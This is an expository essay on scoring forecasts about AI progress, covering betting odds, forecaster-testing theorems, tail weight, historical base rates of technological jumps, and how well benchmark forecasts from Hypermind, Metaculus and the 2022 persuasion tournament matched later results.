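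A reader of Christiano's 2022 terms worked out stakes for the Olympiad bet on Manifold's play-money market. Each man would start with 1,000 units, and Christiano would stake 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. If there was a gold, Yudkowsky would have 1,333 units and Christiano 667, the correct ratio of 2 to 1. But the reader's odds of 9 to 1 were slightly off. Kelly's rule gives a price of 12%, so Yudkowsky should stake 45 units. If there was no gold, Christiano would then have 1.10 times as many units as Yudkowsky, instead of 1.08 times.

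Bets on these questions are also lopsided. The gradualist has to risk 60% of his money to win 8.6 units, and few people would do that on a first guess. The calculation also works only if each bet ends before the next begins. If 32 questions about AI all resolve on the last day of 2027, nobody can stake 60% of the same money on each one. Another trader in the Olympiad market had a related complaint: he thought the price was a bargain but expected his money to be tied up for years. Log scores avoid both problems because a forecaster can record any number of probabilities at once without staking money.

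### Testing one forecaster, and testing two

Calibration is the usual way to check a single forecaster, and one who knows the true probabilities will almost certainly pass in the long run. But a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can pass too, whatever happens, as Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 (described in Pomatto 2021, *Testable forecasts*). The ignorant forecaster has to randomize his forecasts. If he were forecasting the weather without randomizing, for example, it might rain on exactly the days when he gave rain less than a 50% chance, and he would be badly calibrated.

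The problem extends well beyond calibration. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) proves that if a test never rejects the true probabilities, a forecaster can produce forecasts that pass it on every possible sequence of outcomes. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. For any random process nature might use, forecasting the true probabilities passes the test. The minimax theorem, a basic result about such games, then implies that a single randomized strategy passes whatever nature does.

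Pomatto describes a trick that lets an ignorant forecaster pass some tests. Suppose a tester passes anyone who gives the actual sequence of outcomes a higher probability than a fixed benchmark forecast does. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sequences of answers. The ignorant forecaster copies the benchmark, but picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and spreads its probability over the other 1,023. He beats the benchmark on all of those, so he fails only one time in 1,024. If the benchmark treats all sequences as equally likely, though, he beats it by a factor of only 1.001, so he would fail a test that required a factor of 20.

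One remedy is to restrict the kinds of process that forecasters may propose. Pomatto proves exactly which restrictions make a test possible, and shows that the best tests compare a forecaster with an imaginary rival who spreads belief over all the permitted processes. Stewart, an economist at the University of Toronto, showed another remedy: a tester with prior beliefs about the process can test a single expert by accepting a small risk of failing a genuine one. Neither remedy suits the dispute over AI very well, because the two sides disagree about which processes are plausible.

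Comparing two forecasters works better than testing one alone. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) multiply the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened and choose the forecaster with the larger product, which is equivalent to using the Bayes factor. If one forecaster knows the true probabilities, this test identifies him with any desired reliability within a fixed number of periods, unless the other's forecasts are close to his in nearly all of them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain that the presence of an informed rival reverses the earlier impossibility result, because an ignorant forecaster can protect himself against every possible sequence of outcomes but can't also do as well as someone who knows the process.

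Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, proposed a different comparison, called cross-calibration, which groups the occasions by what both forecasters said. If it rains on some fixed share of the days when one said 40% and the other 30%, that share can't match both numbers, so at least one forecaster must fail. A forecaster with the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. An ignorant forecaster fails unless the true process belongs to a set that is small in a technical sense. The waiting time is finite but may have no fixed upper limit, unlike in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's comparison.

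The two methods differ most when neither forecaster is right. Suppose the gradualist assigns a 5% chance to each of 100 independent events, the jump forecaster assigns 20%, and 11 happen. The Bayes factor is almost exactly 1, so the comparison is a tie, even though both did badly. If 5% were right, 11 or more events would happen only about 1% of the time, and if 20% were right, 11 or fewer would be about as rare. Both forecasters would eventually fail a cross-calibration test. Feinberg and Stewart point out that a purely comparative test always has this weakness when no informed forecaster takes part.

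Kavaler and Smorodinsky accept that limitation in their 2019 paper, because someone who must act has to follow one forecaster or the other. In their example, a fair coin decides whether it rains, and one forecaster always says 60% while the other always says 10%. Both are wrong, but the first is closer, and the Bayes factor would favor him by about 20 to 1 within a week. They also prove that the Bayes factor is essentially the only comparison that treats the forecasters alike, does not favor the worse-informed one when the other has the true model, and gives a forecaster some chance of credit when an event happens that he considered more likely than the other did. They express the result as a share of confidence, which would be 70% for the gradualist after the five quiet questions.

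These theorems support comparing Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts with each other over checking each man's record separately. They also show that one man could beat the other by 20 to 1 even if both have a poor idea of how AI progresses.

### Checking the score as the results come in

Onlookers will check the score after every result and may be tempted to declare a winner when it suits them. The Bayes factor offers some protection against this. Suppose the right probability is 20%. On the next question, the gradualist's lead has a 20% chance of being multiplied by 0.25 and an 80% chance of being multiplied by about 1.19. The average multiplier is exactly 1, so his lead behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 unit and can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever holding 20, however long he plays. Declaring a winner as soon as the Bayes factor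 reaches 20 to 1 therefore favors the wrong forecaster at most 5% of the time.

That guarantee requires one of the two to have the right probabilities. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) drop this requirement and assume nothing about how the outcomes or forecasts arise. They estimate the average difference between two forecasters' scores so far, with a margin of error that holds at every moment simultaneously, so people can check the results and stop whenever they like. The main version needs scores with a fixed maximum and minimum, so they use the squared error of each probability instead of the log score. It also measures who has been better on average rather than who was better every time, which suits forecasters whose views change.

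Their main example compares the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 major-league baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The Vegas odds were better, but the method could show this with 95% confidence only from about the 10,000th game onward. The two forecasts often differed by only a few percentage points, so each game provided very little evidence.

The 2019 World Series provides a short record of seven games. The probabilities that Choe and Ramdas list for the Washington Nationals give a Bayes factor of 1.09 in favor of Vegas after all seven games, or about an eighth of a bit. The Nationals won four games in which Vegas had made them the underdogs, so saying 50% every time would have beaten Vegas by a factor of 1.9. An imaginary Nationals fan who gave his team between 60% and 80% in every game would also have beaten Vegas, by a factor of 1.2. This is too little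 evidence to conclude that fans forecast better than bookmakers. A record of seven questions about AI would be about as weak, unless the two forecasters' probabilities were much further apart.

### An event that happens once

An older theorem seems more encouraging. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who see the same growing body of evidence will come to agree about the future, provided neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Christiano and Yudkowsky appear to meet this condition, since neither rules out much entirely.

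But the theorem doesn't limit how long agreement takes, so it may come only after the event in dispute. Two forecasters might give the same probabilities for every benchmark and every company's revenue until 2035, when transformative AI arrives, but disagree about whether the takeoff will be sudden, with one giving that 30% and the other 90%. Every result before 2035 would have a Bayes factor of 1, so even a thousand of them would not reduce the disagreement. The takeoff would favor the second forecaster by a factor of 3 if it were sudden, or the first by a factor of 7 if it were gradual. Both would then agree about what happened, as the theorem implies, but the evidence would come too late to help anyone prepare.

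Disagreement about when the event will happen is easier to test, because each year without it counts. Suppose one forecaster gives some breakthrough a 2% chance each year and another gives it 10%. Ten years without the breakthrough favor the first forecaster by a factor of about 2.3. If it comes in the eleventh year, the second gains a factor of 5 and ends up ahead by a factor of about 2.1. The eleven yearly questions provide only a little over one bit of evidence in total, because they all concern one event. Yudkowsky had complained about skeptics who keep saying that an advance won't come within some number of years. He said they are right in most years because the advance arrives in only one, and that they may still be saying it two years before it arrives.

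## What makes a forecast's tails long enough

In 2021 Christiano guessed that his critic thought the tails of his distributions were too short. People can check a complaint like that only after they agree how long the tails should be. A forecaster can lengthen a tail only by taking probability from other outcomes, which makes the forecast slightly worse whenever nothing extreme happens. The right length therefore depends on how much worse the forecast becomes in those cases and on how often extreme things happen.

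### Width and tail weight

Suppose three forecasters predict how much AI will improve next year on some measure, counted in doublings, so that three doublings mean eight times as good. All three forecasters have a median of one doubling, but they draw different curves around it.

- The narrow forecaster uses a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.7. About two-thirds of the probability lies between 0.3 and 1.7 doublings.
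- The wide forecaster uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.21.
- The long-tailed forecaster uses a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.7. Near the middle this curve looks much like the narrow one, but it falls far more slowly farther out. Its standard deviation is also 1.21.

The narrow curve is proportional to exp(−z²/2) and the long-tailed curve to 1/(1 + z²/3)², where z is the distance from the median divided by 0.7.

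| Chance of more than | Narrow | Wide | Long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 doublings | 8% | 20% | 12% |
| 3 doublings | 0.2% | 5% | 3% |
| 4 doublings | 1 in 110,000 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 5 doublings | 1 in 180 million | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Of the forecasters, the wide one gives the highest probability of an eightfold improvement (three doublings), but its forecast has a short tail. Beyond about three and a half doublings, the long-tailed forecaster gives a higher probability than the wide one, and at five doublings it gives ten times as much.

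The long tail also lowers the score much less than the extra width does when the year brings exactly one doubling. The long-tailed forecaster then scores 0.12 bits less than the narrow one, while the wide forecaster scores 0.79 bits less. The long-tailed forecaster trails the narrow one by at most 0.23 bits, at 0.3 or 1.7 doublings. It scores 2 bits more than the narrow one at three doublings and 7.5 bits more at four.

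If the narrow curve is right, the long-tailed forecaster loses an average of 0.10 bits a year and would take about 43 years to fall 20 to 1 behind. If the long-tailed curve is right, the long-tailed forecaster gains an average of 0.93 bits a year, but most of that comes from a few extreme years. The narrow forecaster still gets the better score in about four years out of five. A gradualist with too short a tail could therefore win most years and look increasingly reliable until an extreme year occurred.

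The t distribution in this example has a long tail on both sides, so it gives a 12% chance that the measure will get worse. That is unrealistic for records, which can't get worse. A forecaster of records would lengthen only the upper tail.

### Leaving room for a wrong model

Forecasters can get a longer tail without a special curve. They can keep most of their probability on their usual model and put a small weight, e, on the possibility that the model is wrong, using a much broader distribution for that case.

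The combined forecast gives the original a weight of 1 − e, so every outcome keeps at least 1 − e times its original probability. It therefore loses at most −log₂(1 − e) bits on any question relative to the original, which is 0.014 bits when e is 1%, 0.074 bits when e is 5% and 0.15 bits when e is 10%.

Suppose the narrow forecaster gives a 5% chance that their model is wrong and, for that case, spreads the probability evenly from zero to ten doublings. The chance of more than three doublings rises from 0.2% to 3.7%, and the chance of more than five rises from 1 in 180 million to 2.5%. This change lowers the forecaster's log score by 0.06 bits if the year brings exactly one doubling and raises it by 6.4 bits if the year brings four.

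A forecaster who assigns the broad alternative a 5% weight afresh every year could lose up to 1.5 bits over 20 years. Assigning that weight once, for the whole series of years, limits the total loss to 0.074 bits however long the series is. But then each ordinary year counts as evidence against the alternative. One year of exactly one doubling cuts its weight from 5% to 0.9%, and a second cuts it to 0.16%, which leaves almost no protection. A better alternative would resemble the jump view, with mostly ordinary years and an occasional leap, because ordinary years would hardly reduce its weight.

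The size of e has to be estimated separately from the formula, based on how often similar models have failed. Some published AI forecasts have missed by far more than their stated intervals allowed.

### Criteria for "long enough"

Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 95th percentile about one time in twenty. The narrow forecaster's 95th percentile is 2.15 doublings. If the long-tailed curve is right, about 10% of years will exceed that, twice as many as should. If people counted only how often outcomes exceeded the 95th percentile, they would need around 145 independent questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the long-tailed curve.

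Counting is also easy to game. A forecaster could name an absurdly high 95th percentile on nineteen questions and an absurdly low one on the twentieth, and pass. A better method is to penalize forecasters by how far the outcome lands from their stated percentile. They lose 95% of the difference when the outcome is above it and 5% when the outcome is below. They then do best on average by naming the percentile they believe. But this only checks where the last 5% of probability begins. A forecaster could put all of that 5% just above the stated percentile, with nothing beyond three doublings.

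The tail should also match how often comparable jumps have happened (the base rate). This is the most direct check on the tail's size, but it requires a fair sample of past cases and a common unit for measuring them.

Finally, the forecast should still be useful in ordinary years. Someone who considers everything from zero to twenty doublings equally likely has a long tail, but scores 3.5 bits less than the narrow forecaster in a year with one doubling. A reasonable limit might be losing a quarter of a bit in an ordinary year compared with a good short-tailed forecast. The long-tailed forecaster and the one who allows 5% for a wrong model would both meet this limit, but the wide forecaster would not. The exact limit is arbitrary, so forecasters should choose it before seeing the results. The limit expresses Christiano's demand that his critic not give up much on the boring outcomes.

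### Judging forecasters only when something extreme happens

People usually judge forecasts after an extreme event, such as a crash, an earthquake or AlphaGo's victory, and rarely after a quiet year. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this habit can make a bad forecaster look better than an ideal one.

They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each with a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. An informed forecaster knew the predictable part and used it correctly. An uninformed forecaster gave the same long-run distribution every time. An extremist knew as much as the informed forecaster but deliberately raised every prediction by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes.

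| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist was by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. Log scores gave the same result. The extremist scored nearly 7 bits per question worse than the informed forecaster over all cases, and 0.6 bits per question better on the highest 5%.

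The same thing happened with real forecasts of the US economy from 1985 to 2011. Of four statistical models, one that let its parameters change over time predicted output growth best. When Lerch and colleagues kept only the weakest tenth or so of the quarters, the simplest model did best. Judged only on the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

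The bias arises because an extreme outcome is usually due partly to bad luck that nobody could have predicted. In the simulation, when the outcome was 2, the informed forecaster's prediction averaged only 0.67, though the forecaster had made no mistake. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who expect to be questioned only if a disaster happens have a reason to exaggerate its probability.

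EfficientZero and AlphaGo became test cases because they looked like jumps. Scoring Christiano and Yudkowsky only on such cases favors whoever gave jumps the higher probability, even if that probability was far too high. Grouping cases by what the forecaster said beforehand, as a calibration check does, avoids this bias.

### Why the far tail escapes scoring

Some scores give extra weight to the tail without rewarding forecasters for exaggerating it. One of them uses the ordinary log score when the outcome falls in the tail. Otherwise it uses the logarithm of the total probability the forecaster gave to outcomes outside the tail, so years without an extreme outcome still affect the score.

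Tail-weighted scores help less than one might expect. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that when one of two forecasters has the right distribution, the most powerful test between them uses the Bayes factor for all the data, not just the tails. Lerch and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the ordinary log score usually did about as well as the tail-weighted scores, or better.

A tail-weighted score can even favor the worse forecast. Another simulation drew 100 outcomes from a long-tailed distribution and compared a short-tailed forecast with a better one, an equal mix of the short-tailed forecast and the true distribution. The farther out the tail was set to start, the less often the tests picked the better forecast. When no outcome falls in the tail, the forecast that gave the tail less probability automatically gets the better score.

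This could easily happen with AI. Even if the long-tailed curve in the doublings example is right, there is a 52% chance that 20 years will pass with no year above three doublings. In that case, a score based only on whether each year exceeded three doublings would favor the narrow forecaster by about 1.9 to 1.

Scoring has a deeper limit, which Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*. They studied properties of a distribution's extreme end, such as the rate at which the probability keeps falling. Far from the middle of the t distribution above, doubling the distance makes the probability of a result beyond it about eight times smaller. In a normal distribution, each doubling shrinks that probability by a larger factor than the last.

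Their proof starts with a short-tailed distribution and mixes in a tiny share of a long-tailed one. However small that share is, it supplies nearly all the probability far enough out in the tail, so the mixture is long-tailed in the strict mathematical sense. But a small enough share brings the mixture's expected score as close as one likes to the original's. This holds for every scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts, subject to some technical conditions.

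The log score is a poor test of whether a forecast's tails are long enough. Allowing for a wrong model by mixing a one-in-a-million share of a longer-tailed forecast into a short-tailed one lowers the log score by at most 1.4 millionths of a bit per question. If the short-tailed forecast is right, it would therefore take at least three million questions for the evidence to favor it over the mixture by 20 to 1. If the mixture is right, an outcome that would show this occurs less than once in a million questions.

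Asking forecasters to report how fast their tails fall doesn't help either. Brehmer and Strokorb show that no score can reward the true answer in every case, but they point out that people usually want something less extreme, such as a 99th percentile, which a score can reward. The 2021 complaint therefore becomes testable only when somebody names a finite threshold, such as four doublings, and asks for the chance of exceeding it. Even then the sample may be too small. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists among its limitations that close scores don't guarantee similar tails and that rare events may need large samples.

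### Taleb's objection to yes-or-no questions

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, objects to yes-or-no forecasts of long-tailed quantities because they cover only whether a quantity will pass some threshold, while the gain or harm depends on how far past it the quantity goes. A trader can be right about how often the market will fall and still go bankrupt in one large fall.

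In the doublings example, the wide forecaster gives a 5% chance of more than three doublings in a year and the long-tailed forecaster gives 3%. It would take hundreds of questions like this to tell them apart. But once a year has passed three doublings, the wide forecaster gives a 1% chance that it will also pass five, while the long-tailed forecaster gives 16%. The average factor of improvement is even more sensitive to the tail. It is about 2.25 under the narrow curve but infinite under the long-tailed curve, where the size of the improvement grows faster than its probability shrinks.

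Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, replied with two colleagues that the tournaments were meant to improve people's probability estimates on questions that resolve soon, not to measure extreme risks. That goal doesn't conflict with Taleb's warnings. Anyone who decides how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe relies on some probability of it, whether or not they state it. Tetlock and his colleagues conceded that nobody knows how much their methods improve probability estimates for rare events with huge effects.

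Both sides have a point, and better questions can narrow the gap between them. Forecasters can give probabilities that a measure will double at least two, three, four or five times, which together describe most of the curve. One standard score for whole distributions works this way, adding up the squared error at every possible threshold. The answer at the highest thresholds will still almost always be no. Taleb's objection also matters more for revenue, computing power and the damage an AI might do, which have no fixed upper limit, than for benchmark scores, which can't exceed 100%.

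### How often technologies have jumped

If direct tests of a tail are weak, forecasters have to rely more on history. The most systematic attempt to count past jumps is *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which the research group AI Impacts published in 2015 and updated until 2020. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals, as Christiano did for Go.

*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the George Washington Bridge as an example. Between 1826 and 1929 the longest suspension span grew from 176 to 564 meters, or about 3.8 meters a year. In 1931 the bridge beat the record by over 500 meters, more than a century of progress at that rate.

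AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least 10 years across 38 trends. It called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. Only 14 jumps were both large and robust, and they came from ten events. Twelve of the trends (32%) contained at least one of these 14.

On average, a trend had a large robust jump in about 0.1% of years. The share was higher among new data points, about 1.4%, because new records didn't come every year. These jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. That is close to Christiano's impression that jumps like EfficientZero account for more than 10% of progress in their field, and it fits his rule that they don't account for most of it.

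All these figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose measures that seemed likely to contain a jump. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the group chose them after collecting about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, partly by offering a bounty. AI Impacts calls the result a loose upper bound. Adding more cases would improve the estimate only slowly, since it would take about 2,300 years of data, added up over independent trends, to distinguish a true rate of 0.3% a year from one of 0.1% with odds of 20 to 1.

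The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to past data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Against an exponential trend, it came about 400 years early. But warship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and against a curve that reflects this, it was only 11 to 13 years early. The size of a jump also depends on what is measured. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the first transatlantic telegraph was a jump of about 2,000 years for a 140-character message. The telegraph was so slow that a ship would have been faster for any message over about 1,400 words.

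For AI, the biggest difficulty is choosing the unit for measuring a jump. A jump measured in years of progress at the earlier rate looks enormous if that rate was slow. AI Impacts' cases look different when the jumps are measured in doublings.

| Jump | Years ahead of trend | Improvement | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington Bridge | Over 100 | 1.9 times | 0.9 |
| High-temperature superconductor | 140 | 3 times | 1.6 |
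| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 351 | 4 times | 2.0 |
| *Great Eastern* | About 400 | 5 times | 2.3 |
| Paris Gun (altitude) | 227 | 25 times | 4.6 |
| Intercontinental missile (speed) | About 500 | 35 times | 5.1 |
| Nuclear weapons (power for their weight) | About 7,000 | 2,250 times | 11.1 |

If a measure already doubled every year, an improvement as large as the bridge's would be less than a normal year's progress, and one as large as nuclear weapons' would be only about ten years ahead of the trend. The historical rate of hundred-year jumps is therefore very little use for forecasting a fast-moving AI measure, where such a jump would take about a hundred doublings at once. But an eightfold improvement in a year could matter a great deal even if it came only two years early. Forecasters should give the size of a jump both in years of progress, to show how surprising it is, and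 as a multiple, to show how much has changed.

Some of AI Impacts' findings favor the gradualist view. Measures of features that weren't a product's main purpose, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a ten-year jump. Chess programs improved so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that a single point four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of trend in image recognition, though the earlier trend covered just two years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that jumps of more than about ten years are rare on measures people naturally care about. It finds the arguments that AGI will be an exception uncompelling, though not decisively so.

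Other findings support Yudkowsky's view. Aeroplanes improved gradually for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly far enough. By the time they could, they were about four times as fast as ships. This resembles his expectation that some innovation will move one step of a problem from impossible to possible. Someone tracking the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted this jump, which suggests that forecasters can sometimes replace a long tail with a better model. Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes of pace. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump.

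Grace leaves open whether jumps are rarer where more people are working directly on the measure, which is the question that matters most to Christiano and Yudkowsky.

### Sempere's catalogue and the 5% figure

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind, and read enough about the history of each to judge whether it had ever jumped. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He called 12 of the jumps big, including those in aviation, radar, printing and aluminum, which gives a base rate of 24% for big jumps.

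Sempere's sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but his judgments are looser, because he relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and did not calculate years of progress. He guessed that closer study would show about a third of his twelve big jumps, or 4 of the 50 technologies, to be large and robust. A commenter from AI Impacts said the group had studied eight of the technologies, almost all of which Sempere considered plausible big jumps, and had found large robust jumps in three. That is close to his one-third, though eight cases are very few. Another critic disputed one of the twelve, the transistor. The type Sempere had in mind dates from 1959, and the number of computations a dollar could buy grew at almost the same rate after that year as before.

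Sempere rounded his result to a 10% chance that a technology will ever have a large robust jump. For a technology that does have one, he estimated the chance of it happening in a given year at about 1%, which makes the overall chance 0.1% a year. For AI he raised the 10% to 30% and the 1% to 2%, which he admitted was a matter of judgment.

In the 2021 conversations, participants kept mentioning a chance of about 5% for a big discontinuity. Sempere objected that his base rate was much higher, at 24%. But that figure covers a technology's entire history, and, as another reader pointed out, a jump at the moment AI becomes AGI is a much narrower event. Sempere's own figures for AI imply about a 5.5% chance of a large robust jump in any given decade (30% times 18%, the chance that an event with a 2% yearly probability happens within ten years). His unadjusted figures imply about 1%. So 5% is defensible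 for a decade but too low for the whole history of a field.

One participant accepted 24% for the whole history of a field but said that several facts about AI lowered the chance in this case to far below 5%. The lower estimate explicitly excluded the possibility that this reasoning was wrong. Suppose the reasoning gives 1% but has a 10% chance of being mistaken, in which case 24% applies. The total is then 3.3%, of which 2.4 points come from the allowance for error. When the estimated chance is this small, the forecaster's rate of error can affect the total more than the arguments do.

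## Benchmark forecasts tested against results

Christiano and Yudkowsky wrote down few numerical forecasts, but since 2019 other forecasters have made many in contests, surveys and bets, predicting what AI systems would score on specific benchmarks by fixed dates. Several of the early forecasts were badly wrong, almost always because AI improved faster than expected. The forecasters' tails may have been too short, as Christiano's imagined critic complained, or their whole forecasts may have been too low.

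### Misplaced medians and thin tails

A 90% interval should miss one time in ten, with half the misses above it and half below. If a forecaster's intervals miss half the time, the median may be misplaced or the tails may be too thin. If outcomes are centered on the forecaster's 95th percentile, half of them will land above the interval and almost none below it. If the median is right but outcomes are spread about 2.4 times as widely as forecast, a quarter will land above the interval and a quarter below. Misses on one side therefore suggest a misplaced median, and misses on both sides suggest thin tails or a forecast that is too narrow everywhere.

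Widening a forecast only partly makes up for a misplaced median. If all the curves are normal, the forecaster in the first case scores nearly 2 bits per question worse than someone with the right curve. Correcting the median would recover the whole loss, while widening the curve by the best possible amount would recover only about half.

Benchmark results are correlated, so one extreme year can put all the errors on the same side even if the median forecast was sensible. Several years of errors on the same side are much stronger evidence that the median was misplaced.

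### The first year of Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics contests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, from high school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests video recognition. The fourth benchmark, a version of CIFAR-10, tests whether a program can still recognize images altered to fool it.

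Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four years. Split among 60 to 70 participants, that came to about $20 per person for each yearly question, so most had little reason to work hard.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
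| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If the intervals had been right and the benchmarks independent, at least two of the four results would have fallen outside their intervals about 5% of the time. Both results that did so were above their intervals. Performance improved less than expected only on the benchmark for altered images. This worried Steinhardt because that benchmark measures robustness, a safety property.

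The forecasters' largest miss was on MATH. Their median forecasts were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. In 2021, Steinhardt had been startled that they expected a score above 50% by 2025. The actual score nearly reached the 2025 median in 2022, about three years earlier than they had forecast.

The 50.3% came from Google's language model Minerva, and Google published it on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecasters would have expected too much progress instead of too little.

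Gradualists can explain this jump the same way as the one in Atari. The earlier record belonged to a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated language model, and nobody had trained anything larger specifically for MATH. At least one person had told Steinhardt's group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. But forecasters could have known in 2021 that hardly anyone had seriously tried to do well on it, which was a reason to give high scores more probability. One reader pointed to LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the best score had risen from 7% to 49% within a year of its release.

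Hypermind's website limited how widely participants could spread their probability, which partly explains the short tails. One experienced forecaster complained in 2021 that all his forecasts would have had much longer tails if the site had allowed it. After the results, he thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU score if he could have chosen any curve. For MATH, he thought the result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile.

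Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. The forecast's tail included such a score, but its median was far too low. The website can't explain that error, because the Samotsvety forecasters could draw any curve they liked.

### Whether forecasters corrected themselves

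After the first results, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group making his own forecasts for June 2023. He published them and his reasoning in July 2022 in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Result, June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt's forecast intervals were wide. He gave an 80% chance to a MATH score between 55% and 90%, and the result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The MMLU result fell at the 66th. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the Metaculus crowd made similar forecasts and did slightly better. He acknowledged that two questions are very few, and he also judged any ambiguous results himself.

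The Hypermind forecasters raised their median for MATH in 2023 from 21% to 64%, and the result fell inside their range. On MMLU the result was far above their range, as it had been the year before. This time the median was fairly clearly at fault. Steinhardt had calculated that a system combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would score 74.2%, which was already above Hypermind's median for a year later. He said so publicly a month before Hypermind closed its forecasts.

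The MMLU score was also close to the earlier trend. Steinhardt estimated that the record had been rising about 1.2 points a month. Another twelve months at that rate would have raised it from Chinchilla's 67.5% to about 82%, or from the combined 74.2% to about 89%. The actual score, 86.4% by OpenAI's GPT-4, was between the two. Hypermind's median implied that progress would slow to about a third of its earlier pace. A longer tail would have reduced the penalty, but a forecaster who extended the trend would hardly have needed one.

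Progress on MATH, by contrast, slowed. At the earlier pace, scores would have reached 85%, but Steinhardt assumed progress would be 60% as fast and forecast 71%, very close to the result. The forecast therefore needed some judgment as well as a trend line. Forecasters on Metaculus later became slightly too optimistic. Their last median for June 2023 was 76.3% (Metaculus, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*), and the result fell just below the middle half of their distribution. Results should fall below that range about one time in four, so this one hardly counts against them.

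The forecasts that Hypermind collected in 2021 for later years fared worse. The median forecast for MATH in June 2025 was 52%, with an interval from roughly 40% to 60%. The best score was already 94.8% at the start of that year, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). In July 2022, after seeing Minerva's surprising result, the Metaculus crowd expected 88% by mid-2025, which was still too low but removed most of the error in the median.

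A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), cites the contest as evidence that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress, and that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year. The evidence about experts is weaker than that, because nobody recorded their forecasts in the first year. Steinhardt based his impression of them on his own expectations and informal conversations. In the second year he looked at written forecasts by experts who had chosen to make them. The apparent improvement may partly reflect the difference between casual remarks and considered forecasts.

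### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered 172 forecasting questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had been resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

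| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts on AI | Bayes factor for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

These factors multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, but all four results share a cause, better language models, so the real factor may be only between 2 and 4.

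Christiano's Olympiad forecast of 8% was close to the experts' figure and more than three times the superforecasters'. Yudkowsky's forecast of 16% was seven times the superforecasters' figure. In 2021 he had been reluctant to let superforecasters stand in for his own view on AI questions, and his reluctance was justified on this question.

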